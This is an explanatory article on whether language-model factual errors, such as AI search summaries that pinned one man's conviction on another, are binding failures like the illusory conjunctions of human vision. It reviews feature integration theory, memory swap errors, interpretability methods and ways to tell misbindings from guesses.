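# Are language model factual errors a form of binding failure like illusory conjunctions?

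## What is an illusory conjunction, and what would one be in a language model?

An illusory conjunction is a perceptual error in which a person combines features that were really present but belonged to different objects. The psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt described such errors in 1982. For example, people who glimpsed a green circle and a triangle of another colour sometimes reported a green triangle. Large language models make factual errors that look similar, attaching a true detail about one person or place to another. Whether these errors also have a similar cause is an open question. A model may fail to keep each detail linked to the right person or place, or it may lack the fact and produce something plausible instead.

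In July 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh searched Microsoft's Bing for "Jeffery Battle" and got an AI-written summary about a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor of that name. After the word "However", the summary described the criminal sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a different man convicted of trying to join the Taliban. Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* that the material about each man was accurate and only the combination was false. He knew of no other website that connected the two. Jeffery Battle sued for libel. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration and stayed the case without ruling on the merits.

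In a similar case, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned in December 2025 that a Google "AI Overview", a summary shown above search results, had described him as a convicted sex offender. A First Nation near Halifax had already cancelled his concert because of it, and later apologised. MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*. He is the only source for that explanation; Google referred only in general terms to features that "misinterpret web content or miss some context". *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that he sued for $1.5 million in February 2026 and ended the suit in July.

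### The binding problem

Binding means representing which attributes belong to which entity when several of each are present. The most obvious way to describe a scene, listing the attributes present, leaves this information out. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one unit for each colour and one for each shape. A red apple alone switches on "red" and "apple", which is unambiguous. A red apple beside a green pear switches on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and a green apple beside a red pear switches on the same four units.

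Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put the same point in exact terms. They distinguish a feature code, which records the features present anywhere in a scene, from an object code, which records the combinations present. For the fruit, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the codes look like this:

| Scene | Feature code (red, green, apple, pear) | Object code (red apple, green apple, red pear, green pear) |
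|---|---|---|
| Red apple alone | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Red apple and green pear | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Green apple and red pear | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not vice versa. If the two mixed scenes are equally likely, the feature code lacks exactly one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in a representation as how much it reduces uncertainty about the object code. They can also subtract whatever the features alone explain, and by this stricter measure a perfect list of features scores zero.

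Neural network researchers call this loss the superposition catastrophe. It happens when a network represents several objects at once in the same units, so that the units no longer show which features belong to which object. Frank Rosenblatt pointed out a simple form of it in 1961, and neuroscientists have debated it since the 1970s. One remedy is to give each object a separate place, called a slot, so that its features never mix with another object's. In 2020, Greff and colleagues still considered the inability to bind flexibly the main reason neural networks generalised worse than people.

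Sentences raise the same difficulty as fruit. "Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome" has the same words as "Ann lives in Rome and Bob lives in Paris", so you could not tell them apart from a bare list of names and cities. Language models plainly do better than such a list. *Slot Machines* (2026) notes that they could hardly hold a basic conversation without some form of binding. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, describe earlier findings that language models bind using indices, internal tags that mark an item independently of what the item is. Any likeness to human vision would therefore have to be that models have a way of binding that sometimes fails, as it does in people.

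Models that process images can make errors that closely resemble illusory conjunctions. Huang and colleagues describe a test in which a model had to report the pattern in one cell of a grid. It reported a triangle with an X inside, combining elements from that cell and its neighbour. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images.

The Battle summary may not be an illusory conjunction in the strict sense. Greff and colleagues separate the task of forming distinct entities out of raw input from the task of keeping those entities' features apart afterwards. Bing's model may have represented two men and then given one man's prison sentence to the other, which would be an illusory conjunction. But it may equally have treated two nearly identical names as one name and combined everything it found under it. In that case no attribute moved from one entity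 to another, because the model represented only one. A reader of the summary cannot tell which happened.

### How a language model works, and how researchers look inside

To go beyond the output, researchers examine the model's internal state. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they produce text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. It converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the input and runs again.

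Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position read from the vectors at earlier positions, never later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position on its own. Both parts add their results to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer updates the running vector x in two steps:

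x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This design both helps binding and puts it at risk. Every token has its own running vector, so Ann's details and Bob's can be stored in different vectors. For this reason, Greff and colleagues class models that use this kind of attention as slot-based. But the answer to "Bob lives in" must come from the single vector at the last position. Attention adds whatever it retrieves to the running sum in that vector, so it must retrieve "Rome" and not "Paris", though both are cities and it can read both.

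Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, such as which city belongs to Bob. Huang and colleagues trained probes on vision transformers, which process images. They found less than half of the binding information in the single vector that summarises an image, but almost all of it in the full set of vectors for the image's regions. A network can therefore represent the right groupings in only some of its activations.

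Something similar happens in text. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studied errors in which a model had to recall a value from a long passage and chose a wrong candidate. It reports that when the small model Qwen2.5-3B made such errors, a probe on the last layer recovered the correct value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The information was still present when the model gave the wrong answer, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

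To learn what a model uses, researchers change an activation and watch the output, a technique called activation patching. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes this from probing, which tests what a representation encodes, whereas patching in its classic form gives evidence of cause. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris", and keep the internal vectors. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". When they rerun the Colosseum prompt with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, taken at the word "Tower" in layer 20, the model answers "Paris".

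The patched model has attached a real attribute of one landmark to another, so one misplaced vector is enough to cause this kind of error. The demonstration does not show whether a similar failure happens in an unpatched model.

### Which errors could be misbindings

Researchers usually use "hallucination" to mean a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but they disagree on the details. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. The term suits hallucinations in which a model fills a gap with plausible detail.

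Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly. They call an error a confabulation only if, under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try, the model stays wrong and never expresses doubt. If some variant brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a well-known trick question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The test shows only that the model could reach the right answer, not where the wrong one came from. It therefore can't show whether a semantic illusion is a binding error, although the Moses example looks like one because it credits Moses with Noah's deed.

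A misbinding is narrower than a hallucination and cuts across these categories. It is an error in which the stated attribute is real but belongs to another entity, or to the same entity under another relation. In "Paris is the capital of France", Paris is the entity, "capital of" is the relation and France is the attribute. If a model says Barack Obama was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania, which is Joe Biden's birthplace, the error has the form of a swap between entities. If it says he was born in Chicago, where he built his political career, the city does belong to him, but under a different relation. This second error is less like the human illusion, which needs at least two objects. The model could have the right man and the right set of facts about him, and still choose the wrong fact.

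Even this simple example is ambiguous. Chicago is also Michelle Obama's birthplace, so the answer could be a swap between husband and wife. It could also be a guess based on what is generally plausible, with no particular other entity as its source, since Chicago is a large American city and many American politicians come from large cities. The wrong answer is compatible with all three explanations, so telling them apart requires tests that go beyond reading the answer.

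It also matters where the fact came from. As Lincroft and colleagues note, each run of a model can draw only on the text in the prompt and the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. An in-context fact is one the model has read in its prompt, like Bob's city. The entities and attributes then occupy positions in the text, much as shapes occupy positions in a display, and the model has to keep them apart during the run. AI search summaries use in-context facts to the extent that the model writes them from web pages placed in its prompt.

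A learned fact is one the model stores in its weights. When asked for Obama's birthplace, the model has no passage to consult and must retrieve the city from his name alone. No display contains Obama and Biden side by side, so it is less obvious what "joining wrongly" would mean. Some researchers still see a binding failure here. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) examines a known weakness of language models, which often can't answer questions that go from B to A after training on "A is B". It attributes this weakness to conceptual binding, which joins concepts into knowledge, rather than to perceptual binding, which forms concepts from raw input and gives language models little trouble.

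Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, offer a different account of errors on learned facts. In their main example, the model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart when asked for a musician with links to Warner Bros. Records but not to the act All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, yet the model picks him. Tong and colleagues suggest that training associated the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and that this association outweighed the clue. They call such associations "bindings", so binding here means how strongly two things are associated, not what distinguishes two groupings, as in the fruit example. A strong association can be true, and they found associations of about the same strength behind right and wrong answers.

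### Three claims

The strong claim is that most factual errors are misbindings. If this is true, a model that makes an error usually has the right attribute available but binds the wrong one to the entity, and better binding would remove most hallucinations. The strong claim predicts errors like those in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, where the correct value could still be read from inside the model. But those errors come from tasks that researchers built to strain binding, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary errors are misbindings.

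The moderate claim is that misbindings make up a meaningful share of factual errors and the rest have other causes. This is consistent with Tong and colleagues' classification, which includes errors caused by misleading associations, missing knowledge, wrong knowledge and unstable reasoning. Missing knowledge, for example, is not misbinding, because a model that never learned a person's birthplace cannot have attached it wrongly.

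The sceptical claim is that the likeness between model errors and illusory conjunctions is only verbal. Its best support is that almost any wrong answer of the right type is true of somebody. Whatever city a model names as a birthplace, someone was born there, so even a pure guess will look like a swap once one finds that person. A sceptic can therefore accept that many errors look like misbindings and still deny that binding has failed. A defender of the strong or moderate claim has to show that the wrong attribute came from a particular other entity (or relation), and that this happened because the model failed to keep the two apart.

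The answer may also differ between the two kinds of fact. A model summarising pages about two men called Battle is in much the same position as a viewer looking at two shapes, but a model that misremembers a birthplace may not be.

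## When and why do people join the wrong features?

People seldom notice themselves joining features wrongly in everyday life. Someone looking at a red rose in a grey vase does not usually see a grey rose. Treisman and Schmidt proposed in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted 2012) that focused attention prevents such errors. They expected errors when a brief exposure, too many objects or a competing task stopped people from attending to each object in turn.

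In one experiment, participants saw a row of three coloured letters between two black digits. The display lasted about 200 milliseconds, according to Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. Participants reported the digits first, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. The digits forced them to spread their attention across the whole row. They gave a letter the colour of another letter on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported a correct pair.

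That figure alone does not show that they joined features wrongly. A person who mistakes green for red will sometimes name, by luck, a colour that another letter had. Treisman and Schmidt therefore also measured feature errors, in which people report a feature that was nowhere in the display. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes a version of the experiment in which participants looked for one coloured letter, such as a red N, and said whether it was there:

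| Display | Example | Participants who said "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the red N | red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Contains red and N, but apart | green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
| Contains N but no red | green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

The experiment used five colours and five letters. Of the four colours a participant could mistake for the green of the N, two were in the display and two were not, so a random error was equally likely to produce either kind. Yet participants wrongly said "yes" 13 percentage points more often when moving a colour from one letter to another could produce the target. The 22% rate also suggests that, even in an experiment designed to produce illusory conjunctions, most false alarms came from misperceiving a single feature.

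To test whether participants might have just counted how many of the target's features they had noticed, without joining them, Treisman and Schmidt showed people five coloured letters and asked whether any two matched in both shape and colour. The number of wrong joinings that could create a match predicted people's false reports, regardless of how many features matched in total.

*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) recounts a further experiment that used four shapes differing in colour, size, outline and whether they were filled in. A marker shown after the display indicated which shape to report. Participants reported a feature of another shape more often than a feature absent from the display. This difference disappeared when they no longer also had to report digits.

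*The eye that binds* (Reuther et al., 2019) later reported the same excess. Most participants in its experiments made more conjunction errors than other errors, although individuals differed widely. Researchers still dispute how much of the excess could be due to guessing.

### Feature integration theory

The theory behind these experiments is feature integration theory, which Treisman and Garry Gelade had published in 1980. According to the theory, the visual system first registers simple features across the whole scene at once, in separate maps for colour, orientation, movement and so on. A master map of locations links these maps. Attending to one location retrieves the features there and joins them into a single object. When attention covers a wide area, the person knows which features are present but not how they go together. In terms of the earlier fruit example, the person has the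 feature code without the object code.

Much of the evidence comes from visual search. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* describes the standard contrast, in which people quickly find a target that differs from everything else in one feature but are slow to find a blue square among red squares and blue triangles. Treisman reports that adding items has no effect on search time for single features. When people searched for a green T among green letters of another shape and Ts of another colour, each extra item added about 60 milliseconds. Search time rose about twice as steeply when the target was absent, which fits a search that checks items one by one. Such a search finds a target halfway through on average but must check every item to establish that there is none.

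If the early maps work as the theory describes, people should sometimes know that a feature is present without knowing where it is. Treisman and Gelade tested this with brief displays of red Os and blue Xs that contained either an orange letter or an H. Even when participants misplaced the target by more than one square, they identified it correctly about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

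Treisman acknowledged that some searches fit the theory less well. People find certain combinations, especially of colour and size, much faster than 60 milliseconds per item. She suggested that they may reject a whole set of items at once, such as everything moving sideways, without joining each item's features. Under that explanation, attention is still central to binding, but people need not always inspect objects one at a time.

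### A patient who could not bind

The theory predicts that a person who cannot locate objects will also have trouble joining their features. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this with a patient known as R.M. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* reports that he had a stroke in 1991, aged 54, and another about seven months later. Together they damaged both sides of his posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the upper back of the brain that helps process where things are. Such damage can cause Balint's syndrome, in which people have great difficulty perceiving more than one object at a time.

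Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman reported R.M.'s case in *Science* in 1995. When shown a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a yellow X. He also joined sizes to the wrong shapes, and complained that a colour was "floating off to one side". Healthy people usually make such errors only when the display is brief and they have a second task, but R.M. made them when he could look freely. In later tests with moving letters, he often saw one letter's shape with the other's motion. He sometimes got two features of a letter right and the third wrong.

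R.M. could recognise colours and shapes, so his errors suggest that a person can still recognise features after losing much of the ability to join them. His case also links that ability to location, as the theory predicts. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, argues that the theory remains a powerful way to interpret such cases, despite critical limitations. But Henderson and McClelland doubt that R.M.'s case shows that normal vision handles one object at a time. Their computer simulation, which processes a few objects at once, could also account for the effects of Balint's syndrome.

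### What makes wrong joinings more common

#### Divided attention and brief exposure

In *Attention and Feature Integration*, Cohen and Rafal (1991) studied a woman with damage to one parietal lobe. While she did a digit task in the middle of her view, she made many more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the damage than on the other side. Without the digit task, she made far fewer of these errors on her affected side.

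The evidence from healthy people is less clear. When Treisman and Schmidt removed the digit task, they also changed other conditions. Navon and Ehrlich (1995) argue in *Illusory conjunctions* that the comparison therefore mixed the effect of attention with those of exposure time, uncertainty about the target's position and the delay before the report. When Navon and Ehrlich removed these differences, participants made more conjunction errors than feature errors with or without the digit task. *Demystifying visual awareness* questions what the digit task does. On this view, identifying the letters and digits together is too complex a task, and wrong pairings are just the most obvious errors to make once researchers have adjusted the exposure so that people make errors without merely guessing.

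Henderson and McClelland tried to determine what role the digits play. They flashed two digits and two coloured letters, with one letter on each side of the point where participants were looking. Participants wrongly gave one letter the other's colour when they had to prioritise the digits. They stopped making this error when the digits were still shown but no longer mattered, so seeing the digits was not enough to cause it. When an arrow after the display told participants to report the letter first, the effect weakened but did not disappear, so the delay in reporting the letter was not the whole cause either.

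The position of the digits also affected errors, in a way feature integration theory does not easily explain. Participants made more errors when the letter they had to report was next to a digit, on the side nearer to where they were looking. It made no difference whether the letter that supplied the wrong colour was between the digits or outside them. If features could recombine only within a spotlight of attention, the positions of both letters should have mattered. Henderson and McClelland suggest that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" that disturbs the binding of nearby letters, and that a colour from anywhere in the display can then intrude.

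#### Number of objects and closeness

People can join features wrongly in more ways when there are more objects. Two objects that differ in both colour and shape allow two wrong colour–shape pairs, four allow twelve and eight allow fifty-six. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* credits John Reynolds and Robert Desimone with finding that wrong conjunctions rise exponentially with the number of objects in a receptive field, the region of the scene to which a neuron responds. On this account, attention helps by narrowing that region so that fewer objects compete.

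In many experiments, but not all, people are more likely to join features of objects that are close together. Prinzmetal describes an experiment in which people glimpsed twelve letters in a circle and had to name the red one. Their wrong answers were most often neighbours of the red letter. Henderson and McClelland believe that researchers have mixed two kinds of error. Most experiments placed objects so close together that each made the others harder to recognise, an effect called crowding. Crowding errors occur without a competing task, and one study found them even when people could look for 15 seconds. Errors between distant objects are rarer and typically require a brief display and a competing task. Only these distant errors could support feature integration theory, since crowding can largely or entirely explain the others.

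#### Similarity, grouping and expectation

Treisman found no effect of similarity between objects on how often people mixed up their features. Participants were as likely to give a large filled triangle the blue of a small outlined circle as the blue of another large triangle. She saw this as evidence that the visual system codes colour separately from shape, size and location.

Grouping does affect how often people join the wrong features. Prinzmetal showed twelve people two lines of circles for an average of 80 milliseconds. One circle contained a vertical stroke and another a horizontal stroke, and participants had to say whether any circle contained a plus sign. They falsely reported a plus on 22% of trials when both strokes were in the same line of circles and on 15% when they were in different lines, although the strokes were equally far apart. With two parallel strokes, which cannot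 make a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. Five participants remarked without prompting that they sometimes saw more pluses or strokes than they had been told to expect.

Prior knowledge also affects which features people join. In *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations*, participants made more binding errors when the displayed pairs went against common colour-shape associations than when they agreed with them. The errors may have arisen partly in memory and partly in perception. Such associations make the cause of an individual error harder to identify, because an expected pairing can replace the displayed one even if both objects are clearly visible.

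### From seeing to remembering

Recalling where somebody was born is closer to a short-term memory task than to glimpsing coloured letters. In these tasks, people hold several items in mind for a few seconds and then reproduce one feature of one item, such as the angle of a bar. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* describes how people sometimes give the angle of a different bar from the same display. Researchers call these swap errors, and some models of short-term memory include them as a separate component.

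#### Memory conjunction errors

Mark Reinitz and colleagues showed in 1992 that similar errors occur in recognition memory. Participants studied items made of several parts, including drawn faces, and later picked out the ones they had seen. Some test items combined parts of two studied items. Participants falsely recognised these more often than items that mixed studied parts with new ones. In the same way, someone who has studied the words "blackmail" and "jailbird" may later remember seeing "blackbird".

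Attention also seems to matter. In a 1994 study, Reinitz and colleagues had some participants study faces with divided attention. These participants later accepted recombined faces about as readily as the faces they had seen. They remembered the parts but little about which ones belonged together.

This evidence has a limit that matters for factual errors. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies the wrong combination and the participant only has to say yes. This makes it likely that a person will accept "blackbird" because both halves feel familiar, without remembering how either was paired. That person has lost the correct binding but has not formed a wrong one. Recall is more demanding because the person must produce the wrong attribute without help.

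#### Source confusion

People also attribute memories to the wrong source. Someone may remember a remark correctly but credit it to the wrong friend, or come to believe that an imagined event really happened. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay gave an influential explanation in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They argued that memories usually lack a label naming their source, so people infer it from features of the memory, such as its vividness, its setting and what they were thinking at the time. People confuse sources more often when the sources resemble one another, as when two speakers have similar voices.

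The psychologist Daniel Schacter describes a rape victim who identified the Australian psychologist Donald Thomson as her attacker. Thomson had been on live television at the time, and she had been watching him shortly before the attack. She remembered a real face and joined it to the wrong event. The mistake resembles the Battle summary, which attached a real conviction to the wrong man. But if people infer where their memories come from, such an error can come from misjudging the evidence in memory, without a broken link between two stored items.

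#### The fan effect

In 1974, the psychologist John Anderson studied what happens when people learn several facts about the same thing. Participants memorised sentences such as "A hippie is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. They then judged, as quickly as they could, whether they had studied a given sentence. The false sentences recombined people and places from the studied ones, so participants had to know the pairings, not just recognise the words.

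People took about 1.1 seconds to recognise a sentence when its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and nearly 1.4 seconds when each appeared in three sentences. This is called the fan effect because several links fan out from one concept. Each additional fact learned about a person slows recall of any one fact about them.

Anderson explained it by supposing that a concept has a limited amount of activation to share among its links. In a later version of his theory, the strength of the link from a concept to one of its n facts is

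S = S_max − ln n

where S_max is the strength when the concept has only one fact. With three facts, each link is weaker by ln 3, or about 1.1 units, and weaker links mean slower retrieval.

Participants had learned the sentences thoroughly before the test, and the main result was slower answers rather than wrong ones. The fan effect therefore shows that correctly stored pairings can compete, but not that the competition usually leads to a wrong answer. The effect also depends on how the facts relate to one another. Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks found that people answer more slowly after learning that one object is in several places, but hardly slow down after learning that several objects are in one place. In the second case, they can imagine all the objects in a single scene, so the facts no longer compete as separate items.

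### Three explanations and what they predict

According to feature integration theory, people join the wrong features when attention doesn't select one object at a time. The features of one object can then combine with those of any other. The theory fits the findings from patients and from experiments in which a second task increases errors. It doesn't explain crowding as well, because crowding can produce wrong joinings even when people look at the objects for many seconds.

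Another explanation is that the visual system registers each feature with an imprecise location. In a theory by the psychologist George Wolford, which Prinzmetal describes, a feature's recorded position drifts at random over time. Short drifts are more likely than long ones, which explains why the wrong feature so often comes from a neighbouring object. Drift should also be greater for objects far from where a person is looking. Drift alone cannot explain Prinzmetal's results, because the strokes that people combined most often were no closer together than the others.

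The remaining explanation is interference between codes that share parts. Simple mathematical models of memory show how it works. Suppose a memory adds all its pairings together in one store and retrieves an attribute by comparing the cue with every stored entity. If it holds "Ann, Paris" and "Bob, Rome", and the codes for Ann and Bob overlap by an amount s between 0 and 1, the cue "Ann" retrieves

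Paris + s × Rome

With an overlap of 0.25, the cue retrieves Paris four times as strongly as Rome, so the memory returns the correct city. Suppose five people live in Rome and each overlaps with Ann by 0.25. The cue then retrieves Paris at strength 1 and Rome at strength 1.25, so the memory returns Rome for Ann. The pairing of Ann with Paris is still stored, but the five Rome pairings outweigh it. This misbinding is also close to guessing, because Rome came from all five people combined rather than from any one of them.

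The three explanations make different predictions for any system that stores many pairings:

| | Absent attention | Imprecise location | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors become more common when | the system cannot select one entity at a time | entities have neighbouring positions | entities resemble one another, or many pairings share a part |
| The wrong attribute comes from | any other entity present | a neighbour | a similar entity, or several entities that share the attribute |
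| Errors should fall if | the system handles entities separately | entities are further apart | entities are more distinct, or their facts form one connected whole |

All three explanations predict more errors as the number of pairings grows, so that increase can't distinguish them. It is more informative to look at which entity the wrong attribute came from. Experimenters can vary the distance between two entities while holding their similarity constant, or vary their similarity while holding distance constant, and see which change affects the errors.

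It also helps to check whether people misreport one feature or several features from the same wrong item. *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* asked people to report both the colour and the identity of a target. When they reported the identity of the wrong item, they were also more likely to report that item's colour. Someone who reports both has selected the wrong item but kept its features together, which is a different error from attaching one wrong feature to the right item.

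Learned facts have no place in a display, so for the location explanation to apply to them, "neighbouring" would have to mean that two entities have similar internal codes. Its prediction would then be nearly the same as that of interference. The attention explanation also needs care with language models, because attention in a transformer may not have the function that Treisman proposed for human attention.

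## How can a misbinding be told apart from a guess?

Since almost any city is somebody's birthplace, a wrong birthplace does not show whether a language model mixed up two people or guessed. Psychologists faced the same problem in experiments with coloured letters. Their methods of correcting for guesses apply fairly well to facts in a model's prompt, but much less well to facts it learned in training.

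### Allowing for lucky guesses

The simplest correction for guessing, which Treisman and Schmidt used, is to compare how often people report another item's feature with how often they report a feature absent from the display. In one of Henderson and McClelland's experiments, people reported the colour of an X or an F while an O of another colour appeared on the opposite side. The letters came in four colours, so someone guessing at random would name the O's colour a quarter of the time and one of the two absent colours half the time. If a participant names an absent colour on 20 trials and the O's colour on 18, guessing accounts for about 10 of the 18, and the other 8 may be illusory conjunctions.

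The size of this excess is a poor measure of how often binding fails. Suppose two viewers each see 200 such displays. The first always registers both colours but gives the letter the wrong one 20% of the time, and so reports the O's colour 40 times. The second registers the colours on only half the trials, misbinds them 20% of the time, and guesses on the rest. This viewer reports the O's colour 20 times through misbinding and 25 times by luck, and names an absent colour 50 times. The excess over guessing is 20 instead of 40, although the misbinding rate is the same. A researcher who only checked whether reports of the O's colour outnumbered reports of absent colours would find no illusory conjunctions in the second viewer, because the totals are 45 and 50.

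Ashby and colleagues (1996), in *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, concluded that the traditional method for detecting illusory conjunctions was "fundamentally flawed". They proposed a mathematical model that separates identifying features from binding them and attributes binding errors to uncertainty about where the features are. The model fit data from two new experiments better than a model derived from feature integration theory did. Models of this type have separate probabilities for identification, binding and guessing, and researchers look for the values that best reproduce all the answers, including the correct ones.

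### Wrong feature or wrong object?

An error that is not a guess may still have nothing to do with binding. Suppose someone sees a red T and a green O and reports a green T. On the usual interpretation, they have combined the O's colour with the T's shape. Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, argued that people mistake the O for the T and correctly report the O's colour. Donk ran four experiments designed to separate the two mistakes and found no sign that imperfect binding caused the errors. Two further experiments, with a more typical design, suggested that the same confusion between letters could explain earlier results.

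Prinzmetal and colleagues (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, replied that such confusion could cause errors but cannot account for many published findings. The plus signs from Prinzmetal's 1981 experiment seem to be a good example. No circle in those displays contained a plus, so people could not have seen one by picking the wrong circle. Donk's explanation remains plausible for experiments with one target and one distractor, but it is hard to extend to every illusory conjunction.

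The same question arises when a model reads that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, and then answers that Ann lives in Rome. It may have attached Bob's city to Ann, or it may have looked up Bob by mistake and read off his city correctly. Either error is a misbinding, since Rome belongs to Bob, but only the first can be an illusory conjunction in the strict sense.

Asking the model for a second attribute, as experimenters have done with people, would also help. If the prompt also states each person's job, a researcher can ask for Ann's job in a separate run and see whether the model gives Bob's. The runs need to be separate because if the model has already written "Rome", that answer might influence which job it gives.

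### Dividing errors into swaps and guesses

In 2009 Paul Bays, Raquel Catalao and Masud Husain published a method that divides short-term memory responses into correct reports, swaps and random guesses. It suits tasks with a continuous range of answers, such as the points on a colour wheel. *mixtur*, a guide to software for analysing such tasks, gives the formula, here with its terms slightly rearranged:

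p(r) = (1 − p_n − p_u) φ(r − θ) + (p_n / n) Σ φ(r − θ_i) + p_u / 2π

The response r is an angle on the wheel, θ is the correct angle, and θ_i are the angles of the n other items. The function φ is a bell-shaped curve that allows for imprecise memory. The probability of a swap is p_n, which the formula divides equally among the other items, and the probability of a random guess is p_u. A guess is equally likely to land anywhere on the circle, so guessing adds the same small amount, p_u / 2π, at every angle. Swaps therefore appear as clusters around the other items' colours, on top of a uniform background of guesses.

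The calculation is simpler for facts, because a city either matches or doesn't. Suppose a prompt gives 8 people 8 different cities from a pool of 25. For any one person there are 24 wrong cities, of which 7 belong to other people in the prompt. A random guess that misses will therefore land on another person's city 7/24 of the time, or 29%. Now suppose that 80% of the model's errors land there. If s is the share of errors that are swaps, then

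s + (1 − s) × 7/24 = 0.80

s = (0.80 − 7/24) / (1 − 7/24) ≈ 0.72

Out of 100 errors, about 72 are swaps and 28 are guesses. About 8 of the guesses name another person's city by luck, and we can't tell which 8 from the answers. With only 100 errors, chance variation alone would leave s uncertain, between roughly 0.61 and 0.83.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. The calculation assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any of the 25 cities, but a model that doesn't know where Ann lives might favour cities it has just read. If half of its wrong guesses were other people's cities, the same data would give an estimated swap share of 60%. If 80% were, the estimate would be zero.

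Research on human memory has run into the same difficulty. Williams, Robinson and Brady (2023), in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments*, fitted two standard models to the same simulated errors. Both fitted well, but one estimated a swap rate of 20% and the other 9%. The models differed in how they treated responses far from any item's true colour, which can be either guesses or very imprecise memories of an item. The gap between the estimates was large when memory was weak and shrank as memory got stronger. This complicates studies of memory load, because adding items weakens memory and so changes the gap. A third method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, sometimes produced negative swap rates when the remembered items influenced one another.

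#### Are swaps just clever guesses?

A person who has forgotten one item may deliberately answer with another that they do remember. *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* (McMaster, Tomić and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea against the possibility that people confuse similar cues. Ten participants saw six ellipses for two seconds. A second later, a line showed the tilt of one ellipse, and they reported where that ellipse had been. The experimenters made some ellipses nearly round so that their tilt was hard to remember.

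McMaster and colleagues found that participants chose the wrong ellipse's location more often when the tilts were harder to remember. They also measured how imprecisely participants remembered the tilts. Using that imprecision alone, without fitting any parameters, they accurately predicted how often participants would choose the wrong location, so they did not need strategic guessing to explain the errors.

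The result also weakens the case that swaps are binding failures. On this account, each tilt stays joined to its location in memory, and people retrieve the wrong pair because two tilts seem alike. *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* reports evidence from two monkeys that errors arose while the animals were selecting information from memory, and no evidence that they had forgotten an item or failed to store it. One monkey's results were also consistent with misbinding colours and misreading the cue. The small Qwen model described earlier may have made a similar selection error, since its last layer often still carried the correct value when it answered wrongly.

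#### Two-way and one-way errors

An error that gives Ann Bob's city may or may not also give Bob Ann's. Most memory experiments cannot distinguish these cases because they test only one item per trial. In *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026) had people report the colours and locations of all three dots they had seen. Nearly half of what researchers would usually call misbinding was one-way. People reported one dot's colour at another's location, but they had lost the displaced colour or the whole other object and guessed instead.

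When the three dots appeared together, the estimated swap rate was also lower if participants had to recall both the colours and the locations (about 3%) than if the experimenters supplied one or the other as cues (about 15%). Tabi and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. A cue supplies one feature of each object correctly, so their analysis can misclassify a forgotten feature as a swap.

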